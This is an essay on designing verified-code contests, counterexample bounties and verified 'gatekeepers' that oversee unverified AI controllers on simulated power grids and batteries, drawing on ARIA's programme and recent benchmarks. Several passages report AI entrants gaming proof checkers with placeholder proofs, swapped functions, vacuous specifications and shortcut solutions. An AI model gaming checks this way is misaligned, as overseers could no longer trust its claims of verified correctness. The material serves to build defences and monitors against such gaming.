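A correct specification helped a good deal, even after accounting for the fact that it also reveals where to look, but one the model wrote itself made no clear difference. When the model wrote its own, it still produced a verified program and a matching, working repair for about 85% of the issues. A judge who counted proofs would have scored this highly, but AI auditors failed about half of the specifications behind the successful repairs, usually because they described some of the affected functions correctly and left out others.

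The gain from a correct specification may be somewhat inflated, because the agents that wrote the specifications had seen the real repair and the hidden tests and could have included information that the issue lacked. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues had an auditor try to reconstruct the repair from each specification, and they rejected those where it succeeded. They acknowledge that a few specifications still reveal slightly more than the issue does.

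A system that writes its own specifications can also leave them out. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system that turns programming exercises into Dafny code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval exercises. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't specify what the output had to satisfy, so the proofs established little more than that the programs were well formed and would finish. The system's instructions had asked for example checks to run later, and during verification Dafny assumes that these checks will pass. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting a single acceptance rate, rather than the system.

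With proper specifications, writing everything from an informal request remains much harder than filling in a ready-made file. Vempaty and colleagues cite a best earlier end-to-end score of 5.5%, by GPT-5.5, on 687 exercises from VeriContest, a benchmark of verified Rust programs. Their own system reached 7.8%, though it had more attempts. These rates aren't directly comparable with Yao's 95%, because the language and tasks differ, but they suggest that systems will take longer to saturate the end-to-end variant.

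A sponsor can run both variants on the same tasks. Entrants first work from the ordinary-language request and submit their specifications, which the judge scores by how many correct behaviours they accept and how many wrong ones they reject. The organiser then releases the official specifications, and entrants repeat the tasks using them. The difference between an entrant's two results shows how much worse it does when it has to work out what people want. Without the second stage, nobody could tell whether a failure came from a misunderstanding or from a weak prover.

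### From single functions to whole components

Most solutions in the vericoding benchmark are under 100 lines long. Real software has many interdependent parts, and a change in one can invalidate a proof in another. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent (a model that can edit files and run tools by itself) had 90 minutes to write each project's functions and prove every specification.

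The best agent, GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. The unproved specifications tended to depend on invariants (properties that stay true at every step as a program runs) that the agents had failed to find. In the completed projects, most of the proof text was lemmas that several specifications shared.

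Ye and colleagues give no credit for a partly proved project, because the missing proof may concern the property that the code violates. This is the right rule for software that someone intends to use, but it makes progress look more abrupt than it is, so the organiser should also publish the partial results. The figure of 27 may rise soon, since the weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, and Yao's results show how much a longer run can change the outcome.

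Vero has few concurrent programs because they are hard to translate into Lean. In *Metron*, the American company Galois criticizes existing benchmarks for similar gaps and describes a new one it is building with ARIA funding. Galois wants to test AI on industrial systems, including their concurrency and their interactions with the operating system, and to measure partial abilities as well as passes and failures. The tasks will stay private, but the tools will be public so that AI companies can use them in training. That should improve the models, and it will probably make the benchmark too easy sooner.

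Generating verified code at scale would be a large step beyond what human experts have done. The usual reference point is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. ARIA puts its verification at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. This rate is only a rough guide to other projects because it depends heavily on the code and the properties to be proved.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to beat that rate by verifying the handshake code in WireGuard, a program for private connections over the internet. During the handshake, two machines identify each other and agree on keys. The handshake code in the Linux kernel is about 1,200 lines long, and verifying it at seL4's rate would take three and a half person-years. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., aim to do it in days or weeks with AI, using different proof tools. They want to prove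 that the code follows the protocol and has no memory errors.

The WireGuard teams have to verify code that is already in use, whereas a vericoding entrant can write code that is easier to verify. In Vero this freedom made little difference overall. In 13 pairings of agent and project, the agent completed the project only when it could write its own code, and in 17 only when it had to use the reference code. A sponsor who wants to protect existing systems may therefore prefer to require entrants to verify the existing code, which removes the question of whether anyone will adopt a replacement.

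Galois will also treat a detailed report of where the tools failed as a success. This makes sense in a project that is funded in advance. In a contest, the same rule would let an entrant win by documenting a failure, so such a report deserves at most a small separate prize.

AI systems can already turn a request for a small software component into a tested product. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reports a case in which agents turned an ordinary-language description into an interpreter for a 47-instruction language, together with its specification and a proof in Rocq. The interpreter passed all 265 tests that the model wrote for it. This is a useful intermediate step, although the same misunderstandings may affect both the program and the tests because the model wrote both.

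### A worked target: the SSH boundary

One example target in ARIA's call is a verified SSH boundary. SSH (Secure Shell) is the protocol administrators use to log in to servers over a network, and a flaw in the program that answers these logins can give an attacker complete control of the machine. The boundary is the part of the server that handles messages before anyone has logged in, including the code that reads incoming packets, sets up the encrypted connection and checks who the user is. ARIA knows of no existing system with a single machine-checked proof for the whole boundary.

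The threat model is an attacker on the network who has not logged in and can send any bytes to the server. The attacker may try to corrupt the server's memory, make it track the login stage incorrectly, or get in without permission.

ARIA's sketch of the specification has four requirements. They must hold for any input and for any order of events, including signals, which are interruptions from the operating system:

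- The server either processes a message as the SSH standard prescribes or rejects it.
- Malformed messages never cause memory errors.
- The connection moves from one stage to the next only in ways that the standard permits.
- The server opens a session only after a complete and valid login by an authorised user.

A carelessly written server might record a login as successful if an attacker who has not logged in sends it the message that servers normally use to announce a successful login. The third requirement forbids this, because the standard has no step in which a client's announcement completes the login. The mention of signals also matters because the regreSSHion bug, ARIA's example of the danger, arose when a signal interrupted the server at the wrong moment.

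A server that rejects every message would meet all four requirements in the sketch as written. A contest therefore needs a fifth requirement, that a client which follows the protocol and holds an authorised key can log in. This is hard to specify because an attacker may flood the server with connections. The specification must either set the number of connections the server has to handle or explicitly exclude such attacks.

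Someone also has to translate the SSH standard, a set of English documents, into logic. Two teams could do this separately, compare their versions, and also check them against existing servers. But earlier researchers who formalised parts of the protocol found that even mature servers broke the standard in places, so a mismatch between a server and the formal version may come from a fault in the server.

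Under ARIA's call, the proof would assume that the operating-system kernel and basic encryption routines are correct, and ARIA points to existing verified libraries for the encryption. The compiler and processor must also be trusted unless the proof extends to machine code, so ARIA asks applicants to state the level at which their claim holds. The call excludes configuration errors, social engineering of employees, supply-chain tampering, and physical side channels. An attacker who steals an administrator's key can therefore log in without violating the guarantee.

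ARIA plans to judge its teams on qualities such as the precision of the specification and the realism of the threat model. This suits a funder who meets them regularly, but a contest needs conditions that any two judges would apply in the same way. An entry might count as done when it meets these five:

1. The organiser can rebuild the server from its source code and check the proof, which uses only the listed assumptions.
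2. The theorem is exactly the one that the organiser published, including the requirement to admit authorised users.
3. Several common SSH clients can log in without modification, and the server handles an agreed number of logins per second.
4. A sealed collection of malformed and out-of-order messages causes no crash and opens no session.
5. An independent red team finds no break within the threat model in a fixed period.

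The last two check the specification and the assumptions for mistakes that the proof cannot reveal, but passing them does not prove anything further about the code.

The target can be set at three levels. The lowest, ARIA's minimum, is the boundary itself, and the organiser could supply unverified code to take over after login. The next level adds the code that lets several sessions share one connection. The highest is a complete server that can replace an existing one. ARIA's funded teams, typically of two to four people, get six weeks to build and prove something before each round of attacks. At seL4's rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in that time, so AI would have to do nearly all of the proving even at the lowest level.

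### How entries go wrong

A proof may contain a step that nobody has proved. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny lets a programmer write "assume false", from which anything follows. The vericoding benchmark's script searches for such phrases, but a list of forbidden words is easy to get round, and new tricks will appear. Ye and colleagues use a stronger check, which rejects any proof that depends on axioms outside an allowed list. Their grader also copies only the entrant's permitted sections into a fresh version of the task, so changes to the specification have no effect.

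Another loophole in Lean lets a programmer prove a theorem about one function but run a different one in its place. The theorem is then true but doesn't apply to the program that actually runs. Ye and colleagues look for this with a set of rules and an AI judge. Such checks are necessary even with capable entrants. When their best agent failed to complete a specification, 14% of the time it was because the grader classed the attempt as cheating.

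Some assumptions are legitimate, as with the encryption routines in the SSH server. The organiser should test these against the behaviour of the real code. Ma and colleagues allowed axioms about existing functions that the repair called but did not change. They ran each function on a large number of generated inputs and rejected the axiom if any result contradicted it. Passing these tests does not prove an axiom true, so the accepted axioms stay in the trusted base.

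Empty specifications need different checks. Suppose the request is to return the largest number in a list, but the entrant's specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 provably meets that specification, even though the correct answer for [5,3,7] is 7. Vempaty and colleagues propose a filter that takes less than a hundredth of a second and requires the program's stated guarantee to mention a property from a separate specification file. The filter would reject this program, but the entrant could get past it by naming the useless condition and putting it in that file. The filter could also reject a good guarantee written in the wrong place.

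The filter is therefore only a first step before tests with correct and wrong behaviours. Every program that Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts passes the filter, yet 11% of the verified programs in one set of Rust exercises and 15% in another failed hidden tests. For repairs to existing software, Ma and colleagues also require the old, faulty code to fail verification, since a specification that accepts it cannot describe the repair.

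A specification written by the organiser may be impossible to meet. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. While they were building the benchmark, this option exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. A contest should give full marks for such a proof and then withdraw the task. These proofs do not help with weak specifications, which are too easy to meet.

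Leaked solutions are harder to detect, because a proof that a model memorised in training is still valid. Vero's translations are new, so no Lean solutions were available to copy, although proofs of some of the same projects exist in other languages. Galois keeps Metron's tasks private. However, if entrants use models that run on a company's servers, the company receives every task during the contest, and the organiser should not reuse those tasks. If a task comes from an existing project, the organiser should also remove the project's later history, since it contains the answer.

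A specification can also leak the solution. The binary addition task comes with a function that converts a list of digits to an ordinary number. In Yao's trials, one model's proposed solution to a similar task converted both inputs, added them with Lean's built-in addition and converted the result back. This gives the right sum but avoids the method the task was meant to test. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this in Dafny and Verus by marking such functions as usable in specifications but not in running code.

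Finally, correct code may be too slow. A program that sorts a list by trying every possible order meets the specification for sorting, but it has to consider up to 3.6 million orders for ten items and about 2.4 quintillion for twenty. Agents in Vero made milder choices of this kind. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent replaced an efficient method with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. The organiser should run accepted programs on inputs of increasing size and compare their times with those of a reference program. This would also reveal programs that do not run at all. On one large set of exercises, about 3% of the verified programs from Vempaty and colleagues' rebuilt system failed to compile into Python or could not run in the test set-up.

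### A scoring rule and two entries

Under a simple rule, each task scores D × S × U if the checker accepts the proof and the program passes all the checks above, and zero otherwise.

D is difficulty, which the organiser fixes before the round. Here it is 1 for a function, 10 for a module of several connected functions and 100 for a complete component. Trial runs are a better basis for these weights than specification length, which Bursuc and colleagues found to be a poor guide to difficulty.

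S, for speed, is the reference program's running time divided by the entrant's, capped at 1. Any program more than ten times slower than the reference scores zero. U, for usefulness, is 2 for a program that can replace one already in use and 1 otherwise. A component scores only if the entrant proves all of its specifications.

Suppose a round has 200 functions, 20 modules and 2 components, and two teams, Alder and Birch, enter. The checker accepts 198 of Alder's functions, but five of these depend on an unlisted axiom and three are too slow, so 190 count. Alder also completes ten modules, four of them at half the reference speed, and proves 46 of the 50 specifications for one component. Birch completes fewer functions and modules but finishes a component that runs at 80% of the reference speed and can replace an existing program.

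| | Alder | Points | Birch | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 190 | 190 | 120 | 120 |
| Modules at full speed | 6 | 60 | 8 | 80 |
| Modules at half speed | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Components | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 × 0.8 × 2 = 160 |
| Total | 200 tasks | 270 | 129 tasks | 360 |

Birch wins although Alder completed far more tasks. A sponsor who wants usable software would hope for this result, but it depends on the weights. If a component had a difficulty of 43 instead of 100, Alder would win by about a point. The organiser therefore has to publish the weights before the round and not change them afterwards. It could also cap the points from functions, because 200 easy tasks are worth as much here as two components that nobody has built before.

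If entrants write their own specifications, the judge can check that each specification accepts all correct behaviours, then multiply the entrant's score by the share of wrong behaviours it provably rejects. Birch's component would earn 144 points instead of 160 if its specification rejected 90% of wrong behaviours, and no points if it rejected none, however good the proof.

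## Verified gatekeepers in simulated physical systems

A proof about an SSH server need only cover the messages the server sends, but a proof about a power grid controller also needs a world model, because a well-formed command may still cause a blackout. In a gatekeeper challenge, as in the pump example, the AI controller stays unverified and the guarantee covers only the component between the controller and the machinery.

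The organiser supplies a simulated system, such as a power grid, a vehicle or a supply chain, along with its world model, a specification and several AI controllers. Each entrant supplies a gatekeeper and a backup controller. At every step the AI controller proposes an action, and the gatekeeper passes it, alters it, or blocks it and lets the backup controller act instead. The entrant must also prove an upper bound on the probability of harm during a run. The bound must hold whatever the AI controller proposes, since next year's version may behave differently.

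A backup controller's options depend on the system. A car can brake to a stop. A medicine supplier can return to its standing orders, but deliveries may take weeks, so the gatekeeper has to act long before stock runs out. Operators can't simply switch off a power grid. When ARIA looked for suitable problems in 2024, it wanted ones that come in many sizes, are already well understood by scientists, aren't sensitive to small differences in initial conditions, and have an existing controller for comparison. Managing a grid battery meets all four conditions.

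### A battery and a town

Suppose a single cable connects a town to the national grid. The town draws at most 20 megawatts (MW). A nearby battery stores up to 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and can charge or discharge at up to 40 MW. Every half-hour, an AI controller decides whether to buy electricity, sell it or wait. It makes money by buying when prices are low and selling when they are high. If the cable fails, trading stops at once and the battery has to supply the town alone. Harm in this example means that the town loses power.

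Each run lasts a week and starts with 80 MWh in the battery. In the world model, the cable fails in 1% of weeks, and never more than once a week. 99% of failures last two hours or less.

Supplying the town for two hours takes up to 40 MWh, so the gatekeeper allows a proposal only if it leaves at least that much in the battery. The proof resembles the one for the pump. The battery starts above 40 MWh and no permitted action takes it below, so it can supply the town for two hours whenever the cable fails. Harm requires a longer failure, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 in any week. The entrant can therefore claim that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 10,000 per week.

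A gatekeeper that checked only the next half-hour would require just 10 MWh in the battery, enough to guarantee the town power for that time. But if the cable fails for an hour, the town loses power halfway through, and by then no action can prevent it. A good gatekeeper must keep the system out of every state from which harm is unavoidable, and there are several ways to do this.

### Techniques for entrants

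Simplex is a design with two complete controllers and a switch between them. The AI controller runs by default. Before each action, a monitor computes the resulting state and checks whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from there. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over until the system is well inside the safe region. The battery's backup controller, for example, might charge it at full power until it holds 60 MWh and then return control to the AI controller.

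The entrant only has to prove that the backup controller and the switching rule are correct. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists a version of Simplex that works without access to the model, and a similar design in which a low-level safety monitor surrounds a learned driving planner. ARIA's original programme also called for a backup policy that would perform less well but stay safe in a wider range of situations.

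A shield corrects single actions instead of taking over. If the system has a limited number of states, the entrant can compute the shield in advance by working backwards from harm:

1. Mark every state in which harm has occurred.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.
4. Allow an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state.

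*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) describes two strengths of classical shields like this one. A system that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one. The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a controller that would have been safe without it.

Control barrier functions suit systems that change continuously. The entrant finds a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the gatekeeper limits how quickly h may fall. When decisions are made in steps, the condition is h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the entrant chooses. If h starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it from becoming negative. The gatekeeper picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed.

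For the battery, h can be the stored energy minus 40 MWh. Suppose the battery holds 55 MWh and the AI controller proposes to sell at the full 40 MW for half an hour, which would leave 35 MWh. The table shows how each technique responds.

| Technique | Response | Energy after half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Blocks the sale and charges | 60 MWh |
| Shield | Cuts the sale to 30 MW | 40 MWh |
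| Barrier function with γ = 0.5 | Cuts the sale to 15 MW | 47.5 MWh |

The barrier function is needlessly cautious here, because a battery can stop selling instantly. It makes more sense for a car, which needs 75 metres to stop if it is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. For the car, h has to be the distance to an obstacle minus the braking distance, because the distance alone would still be positive a metre before the crash. In general, the entrant must prove that from every safe state some possible action satisfies the condition, and this is usually the hard part.

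A suitable h would be hard to write down for a grid with hundreds of lines and batteries. A learned certificate is a neural network used as h. The entrant trains the network, and a verifier searches for states in which it violates the required conditions. The entrant adds any such states to the training data and repeats the process until the verifier proves that none remain.

Some certificates also bound the probability of harm. Such a certificate assigns each state a number V that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever harm has occurred. The gatekeeper allows an action only if the expected value of V after the action is no higher than its current value. The probability of harm is then at most the value of V at the start of the run, because a higher probability would make the expected value of V exceed its starting value.

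Suppose V is 0.0001 and an action has a 99% chance of leading to a state with V = 0.00005 and a 1% chance of leading to one with V = 0.004. The expected value is 0.0000895, so the gatekeeper can allow the action. If the worse state had V = 0.006, the expected value would be 0.0001095 and the gatekeeper would have to block it.

ARIA's revised programme document of May 2026 calls neural certificates a promising approach, because a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. A contest could publish a fixed checker for certificates, as it would for program proofs. But the checker has to cover every state the system could be in, and it is unclear how large a grid it could handle.

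### When some risk is allowed

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. If cable failures can last for days, no amount of stored energy makes the town completely safe, so the shield would block every action. The specification therefore has to permit a small risk, which makes shielding harder.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can then be both safe and maximally permissive. In their example, a coin toss decides which of two situations the system enters. Each situation offers a safe action and a risky one that is certain to cause harm. The specification allows harm with a probability of at most 50%, so a controller may take the risky action in one situation but not in both. The shield observes only the situation that came up, so it has no way to distinguish an acceptable controller from one that takes the risky action in both. A shield that allows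 the risky action in both situations is therefore unsafe, while one that blocks it in either situation interferes with an acceptable controller.

A common compromise is to block an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck and colleagues show that this gives no guarantee for the whole run, because small risks add up. If a gatekeeper allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 in each of the 336 half-hours in a week, the risk for the week could reach 3.3%. Contest rules should therefore limit the total risk over a whole run.

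Heck and colleagues also built shields that assume the worst about whatever they cannot observe. These are safe, but in experiments they allowed only the actions that a classical shield would. Shields that assume the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and their guarantee is weaker. A third kind starts out strict and grows more permissive as it processes records of past situations and actions. It kept its guarantee and allowed considerably more actions, though it can need a very large set of records.

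Two gatekeepers can meet the same limit even though each allows actions that the other blocks. There is no ideal gatekeeper to compare entries with, so the judge has to measure how much useful work each entry allows.

### Shields on a simulated power grid

Grid control already has a competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), and a public simulator, Grid2Op, which models power flows, the thermal limits of lines and cascading failures. Malik (2026) writes in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* that learned controllers have done well on these under normal conditions, but real grids hardly use them, mainly because nothing guarantees their safety. Earlier agents learned to avoid overloads as one of their objectives, with no separate component to enforce this.

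Malik added a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would carry more than its limit. The shield then chooses a replacement from a short list of actions known to reduce overloads, changing the proposal as little as possible. The table gives averages over 30 runs on a small grid without added faults. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, and a load of 1 means a line is at its limit.

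| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | 1,820 |
| Learned controller with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | 2,412 |
| Random controller with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | 611 |

The shield improved both safety and reward, so a gatekeeper need not make a controller less useful. When Malik forced a line to disconnect, the learned controller alone failed within 50 steps on average. Adding the shield helped, but it had to intervene often. With both the shield and a higher-level planner, the controller survived to the end with few interventions.

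The random controller's result matters most to a challenge designer. With random proposals, the shielded grid lasted only about half the time, although Malik describes safety as independent of the controller's quality. Looking one step ahead is probably not enough, just as half an hour is not enough for the battery. A gatekeeper whose guarantee held would have kept the grid running whatever the controller proposed. An organiser should include a random controller in every test, since it takes almost no effort and exposes this weakness quickly.

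AI can also help prevent bad proposals. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses a language model to filter or refine the experience a grid controller learns from, and reports gains in reward and safety. Entrants could use this method to make their systems more useful, but it cannot replace the gatekeeper because it gives no bound on the probability of harm.

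### How many clean runs support a claim

If the true probability of harm per run is p, a gatekeeper has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without harm. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper confidence bound on p after n harmless runs. Malik's experiments had 30 runs per controller. Even if all 30 were harmless, they would show only that p is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, the judge needs about 30,000 harmless runs.

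For the battery, that is about 575 years of simulated operation, which would be impossible on real equipment. If a computer simulates a week in ten seconds, the whole run takes 83 hours on one processor and less than an hour on a hundred.

Demanding 30,000 clean runs is stricter than it seems, because an honest entrant with a tight proof would almost certainly fail. A gatekeeper whose true risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 would cause harm in three runs on average, so it would pass only 5% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, its true risk would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

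If the judge has already checked the proof, the runs can be used to try to refute it. A gatekeeper that meets its bound will cause harm in seven or more of the 30,000 runs only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for rejecting the claim. This test is weak by itself, because it would catch a gatekeeper with twice the claimed risk only about 39% of the time. If there is no proof, the judge should require that none of the runs cause harm.

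The organiser can save computing time by making the cable fail in every run. Three hundred runs without harm would then support a 1% bound on the probability of harm given a failure. Multiplying that bound by the 1% chance of a failure gives 1 in 10,000 again. This works only if the entrant proves that harm cannot occur without a cable failure and the estimated 1% chance of a failure is right.

Repeated attempts weaken the statistical evidence. If an entrant could submit twenty versions, each with a true risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had 30,000 clean runs. Each entrant should therefore get one attempt in the final, under random conditions that nobody could know in advance.

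The result also applies only to the AI controllers in the test. A gatekeeper that never fails with a controller that trades cautiously may fail every week with one that drains the battery whenever it can. The organiser should use a capable controller, a random one, and one it has trained to cause harm despite that particular gatekeeper, although only the proof covers every possible controller.

### When the world model is wrong

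A proof gives the probability of harm under the world model. The real probability may be higher, but there is a limit to how much:

P(harm in the real system) ≤ P(harm under the model) + d

Here d is the total variation distance between two probability distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory is the complete record of a run. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. Harm is such an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most d.

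If an entrant proves a bound of 0.0001 and the distance between the world model and the real system is 0.01, the guarantee for the real system is 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. A proven bound ten times smaller would reduce this only to 0.01001. Beyond a certain point, an organiser who wants safer systems should reward better world models rather than smaller proven bounds.

The bound describes the worst case. If the cable fails in 2% of weeks instead of the modeled 1%, and the failures are as short as modeled, the distance is 0.01 but the probability of harm is only 0.0002. If all the extra failures last longer than two hours, the distance is still 0.01 but the probability of harm is 0.0101. Knowing the distance is therefore less useful than knowing which part of the model is wrong.

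As with the pump, small errors add up over a run. If the model's prediction for each half-hour is off by 0.00003, the distance over a week can reach 0.01.

The distance can also be misleadingly large. If the battery loses exactly 5% of its energy when discharging in the model but 5.1% in reality, nearly every real trajectory differs slightly from the predicted ones. The distance could then be 1, which makes the bound useless even though the error hardly matters. Entrants can avoid this by proving their claim for a range of losses, such as 4% to 10%. The distance then has to cover only what lies outside the range.

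### Testing realism

A test can show that d is at least a certain size, but not that it is small, because there is always some event that nobody checked. For example, if a kind of harm occurs in 2% of runs in one simulator and never in another, the distance between the two simulators is at least about 0.02. Given this limit, an organiser has three main options.

The cheapest option is to change the simulator's parameters in secret, which takes little more than computing time. Suppose an entrant's gatekeeper keeps 40 MWh in the battery but ignores losses, and the organiser sets the loss to 10%. The battery then delivers only 36 MWh, and in a two-hour failure the town loses power 12 minutes before the cable comes back. A gatekeeper that allowed for the loss would have kept about 44.4 MWh. The organiser has to publish the range of each parameter, since otherwise nobody could prove anything,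 but it can keep the actual values secret. If the simulator leaves something out altogether, such as overheating, changing the parameters cannot reveal its effects.

A second simulator from another maker can reveal such gaps. One team might assume that a battery can deliver full power until it is empty, while another might model the drop in power as it runs down. In the second simulator, the gatekeeper would have enough energy for two hours but not enough power in the last few minutes. As with independently written specifications, adding a second simulator roughly doubles the cost, and both teams may still make the same mistake. Entrants also need time to connect their software to an unfamiliar interface.

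Real hardware can reveal delays, faulty sensors and other problems that neither team thought to simulate. In a final, each gatekeeper could control a small battery and its electronics while a computer simulates the rest of the grid. Running hour-long trials day and night for a month would give about 720 runs. Even if none failed, they would support an upper bound of only 0.4% on the failure rate, so they could not confirm a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. Hardware tests can expose only large errors, and they are too expensive for more than a few finalists.

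I would use these tests in stages rather than make a sponsor choose one. The organiser can test every entry with hidden parameters, those that pass on the second simulator, and then two or three on hardware. The organiser should publish the proven bound and the realism results separately, because adding them would suggest that someone had measured d.

Some tests should deliberately go outside the published ranges. An entrant's proof doesn't apply there, but a good gatekeeper can still detect that something is wrong. For example, if the battery empties faster than the model allows, the gatekeeper can stop trading and charge the battery. The organiser could award a separate prize for detecting such changes without too many false alarms.

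### Scoring safety together with usefulness

A gatekeeper that blocks every sale and keeps the battery full would win a contest that scored only safety, as would the pump controller that never starts the pump. But the town's operator could get the same safety without using AI.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per week and the operator's existing controller earns £8,000 a week. Suppose also that half of all cable failures last longer than 30 minutes, and that profit grows in proportion to the energy available for trading. Four entrants keep different amounts of energy in reserve.

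| Reserve | Risk per week | Weekly profit | Profit relative to existing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MWh | below 1 in 10,000 | £0 | 0 |
| 70 MWh | below 1 in 10,000 | £6,000 | 0.75 |
| 40 MWh | 1 in 10,000 | £12,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 MWh | 1 in 200 | £18,000 | over the limit |

A sensible rule is to disqualify entries over the limit and rank the rest by usefulness. Under this rule, the gatekeeper that keeps 40 MWh wins. The one that keeps 70 MWh is safe, but the operator would lose money by adopting it. ARIA similarly wanted its teams to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness.

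If the organiser used a single score that subtracted the expected cost of blackouts from profit, the winner would depend on a blackout cost that the organiser had to invent. At £1 million per blackout, the entry with a reserve of 10 MWh scores £18,000 − £5,000 = £13,000 and beats the one with 40 MWh, which scores £11,900. At £2 million, the 40 MWh entry wins with £11,800 to £8,000. A fixed limit also requires a judgement, but people can discuss it openly before the contest begins.

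All entrants should work with the same AI controllers when the judge measures usefulness. Otherwise, a strong controller could make up for a poor gatekeeper. The hostile and random controllers should be used only in the safety tests, since blocking their proposals loses nothing of value.

It is fairer to compare systems by the useful work they do than by how often their gatekeepers intervene. Malik takes a low intervention count as a sign that the controller has learned to behave safely, but a gatekeeper that lets dangerous actions through also intervenes rarely. It may also help to show the AI controller in advance which actions the gatekeeper will allow, an arrangement that Heck and colleagues call a pre-shield. A trading system that can sell only 15 MWh could then save the sale for the half-hour with the best price.

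The organiser can also run the contest at several limits, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The results would show how much useful work is lost at each stricter limit, which an operator needs to know before choosing a limit for a real system.

### What happened to ARIA's plan

ARIA came close to running a programme of this kind. Its original 2024 plan was to use advanced AI to help build gatekeepers, then show that one could work in a critical physical system. ARIA hoped to outperform existing operations in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, and to persuade researchers and governments that powerful AI could be used profitably with quantitative guarantees.

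The work on applications had two phases. In the first, ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams, which would find out what users needed and write models, specifications and a series of increasingly hard test problems. In the second, two to four teams would share a little over £8 million to build a proof of concept and then a product. A separate £18 million grant would pay one organisation to develop the AI methods.

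Nine teams took part from 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One of Oxford's two projects, SAGEflex, is about coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. The researchers say that grid operators have not adopted learned controllers for this because the controllers lack safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists plans for test problems and a software platform that would later support gatekeepers. The project's two main results so far are a method for coordinating large numbers of devices and a study of AI data centres that help to stabilise the grid. ARIA reports that another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

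ARIA dropped the £18 million grant first. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explained that AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money into tools for modelling and proof.

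In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the work on applications, though it let existing projects finish, and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that gatekeepers were far less risky than general access to a chatbot, when it seemed possible that companies would not make their most dangerous models openly available. It concluded that progress had made this hope outdated and that guarantees were needed most urgently in cybersecurity. In a May 2026 document, ARIA added that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

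Most of these reasons concern timing or ARIA's particular aims. Faster progress in general AI should make a gatekeeper contest cheaper, because entrants can use existing models to write the world models and proofs. An international agreement mattered to ARIA's plan for reducing AI risks, but a grid operator who wants to use a learned controller safely doesn't need one. The change of direction also reversed an earlier judgement about what to fund. In 2024, ARIA left verified software out of its call for applications because people already thought it was possible and valuable.

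Slow feedback counts against this format. Dalrymple pointed out that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and ARIA wanted results sooner. A simulated contest can score an entry within hours, but it may take years to learn whether the simulation was realistic and whether an operator will trust the result. Anyone who needs evidence within a year or two would do better with software.

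ARIA cancelled the phase in which teams would have built gatekeepers at this scale, so they have not been shown to work, though ARIA did not give failure as a reason for cancelling. A sponsor therefore has much less evidence about this format than about verified code generation, and should start with a small contest on a single system before paying for hardware. The test problems from ARIA's first phase would be a good starting point, but the sponsor would need permission from the teams, who own that work. ARIA still lists energy and other physical systems as a later goal, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that together meet a specification. It is considering another call for applications in 2027.

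## Bounties for counterexamples to claimed guarantees

A counterexample bounty can start from a guarantee that someone has already claimed, while a gatekeeper contest has to wait until teams have built something. The difficult part is writing the contract, because a guarantee can fail in several ways and whoever made the claim may want to recognise only one of them.

### Four kinds of counterexample

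Suppose a sponsor offers a bounty on the pump controller and its proof that the tank never overflows. Bounty hunters could report four kinds of failure:

- False proof: the checker accepted a proof that contains an illegal step, so the controller may break its specification even when every assumption holds.
- Failed assumption: the proof is valid, but the gauge sticks and the tank overflows.
- Weak specification: the proof is valid and the gauge works, but the controller never starts the pump and nobody has water.
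- Unproved part: the controller works, but the program that shows the water level to the owner crashes.

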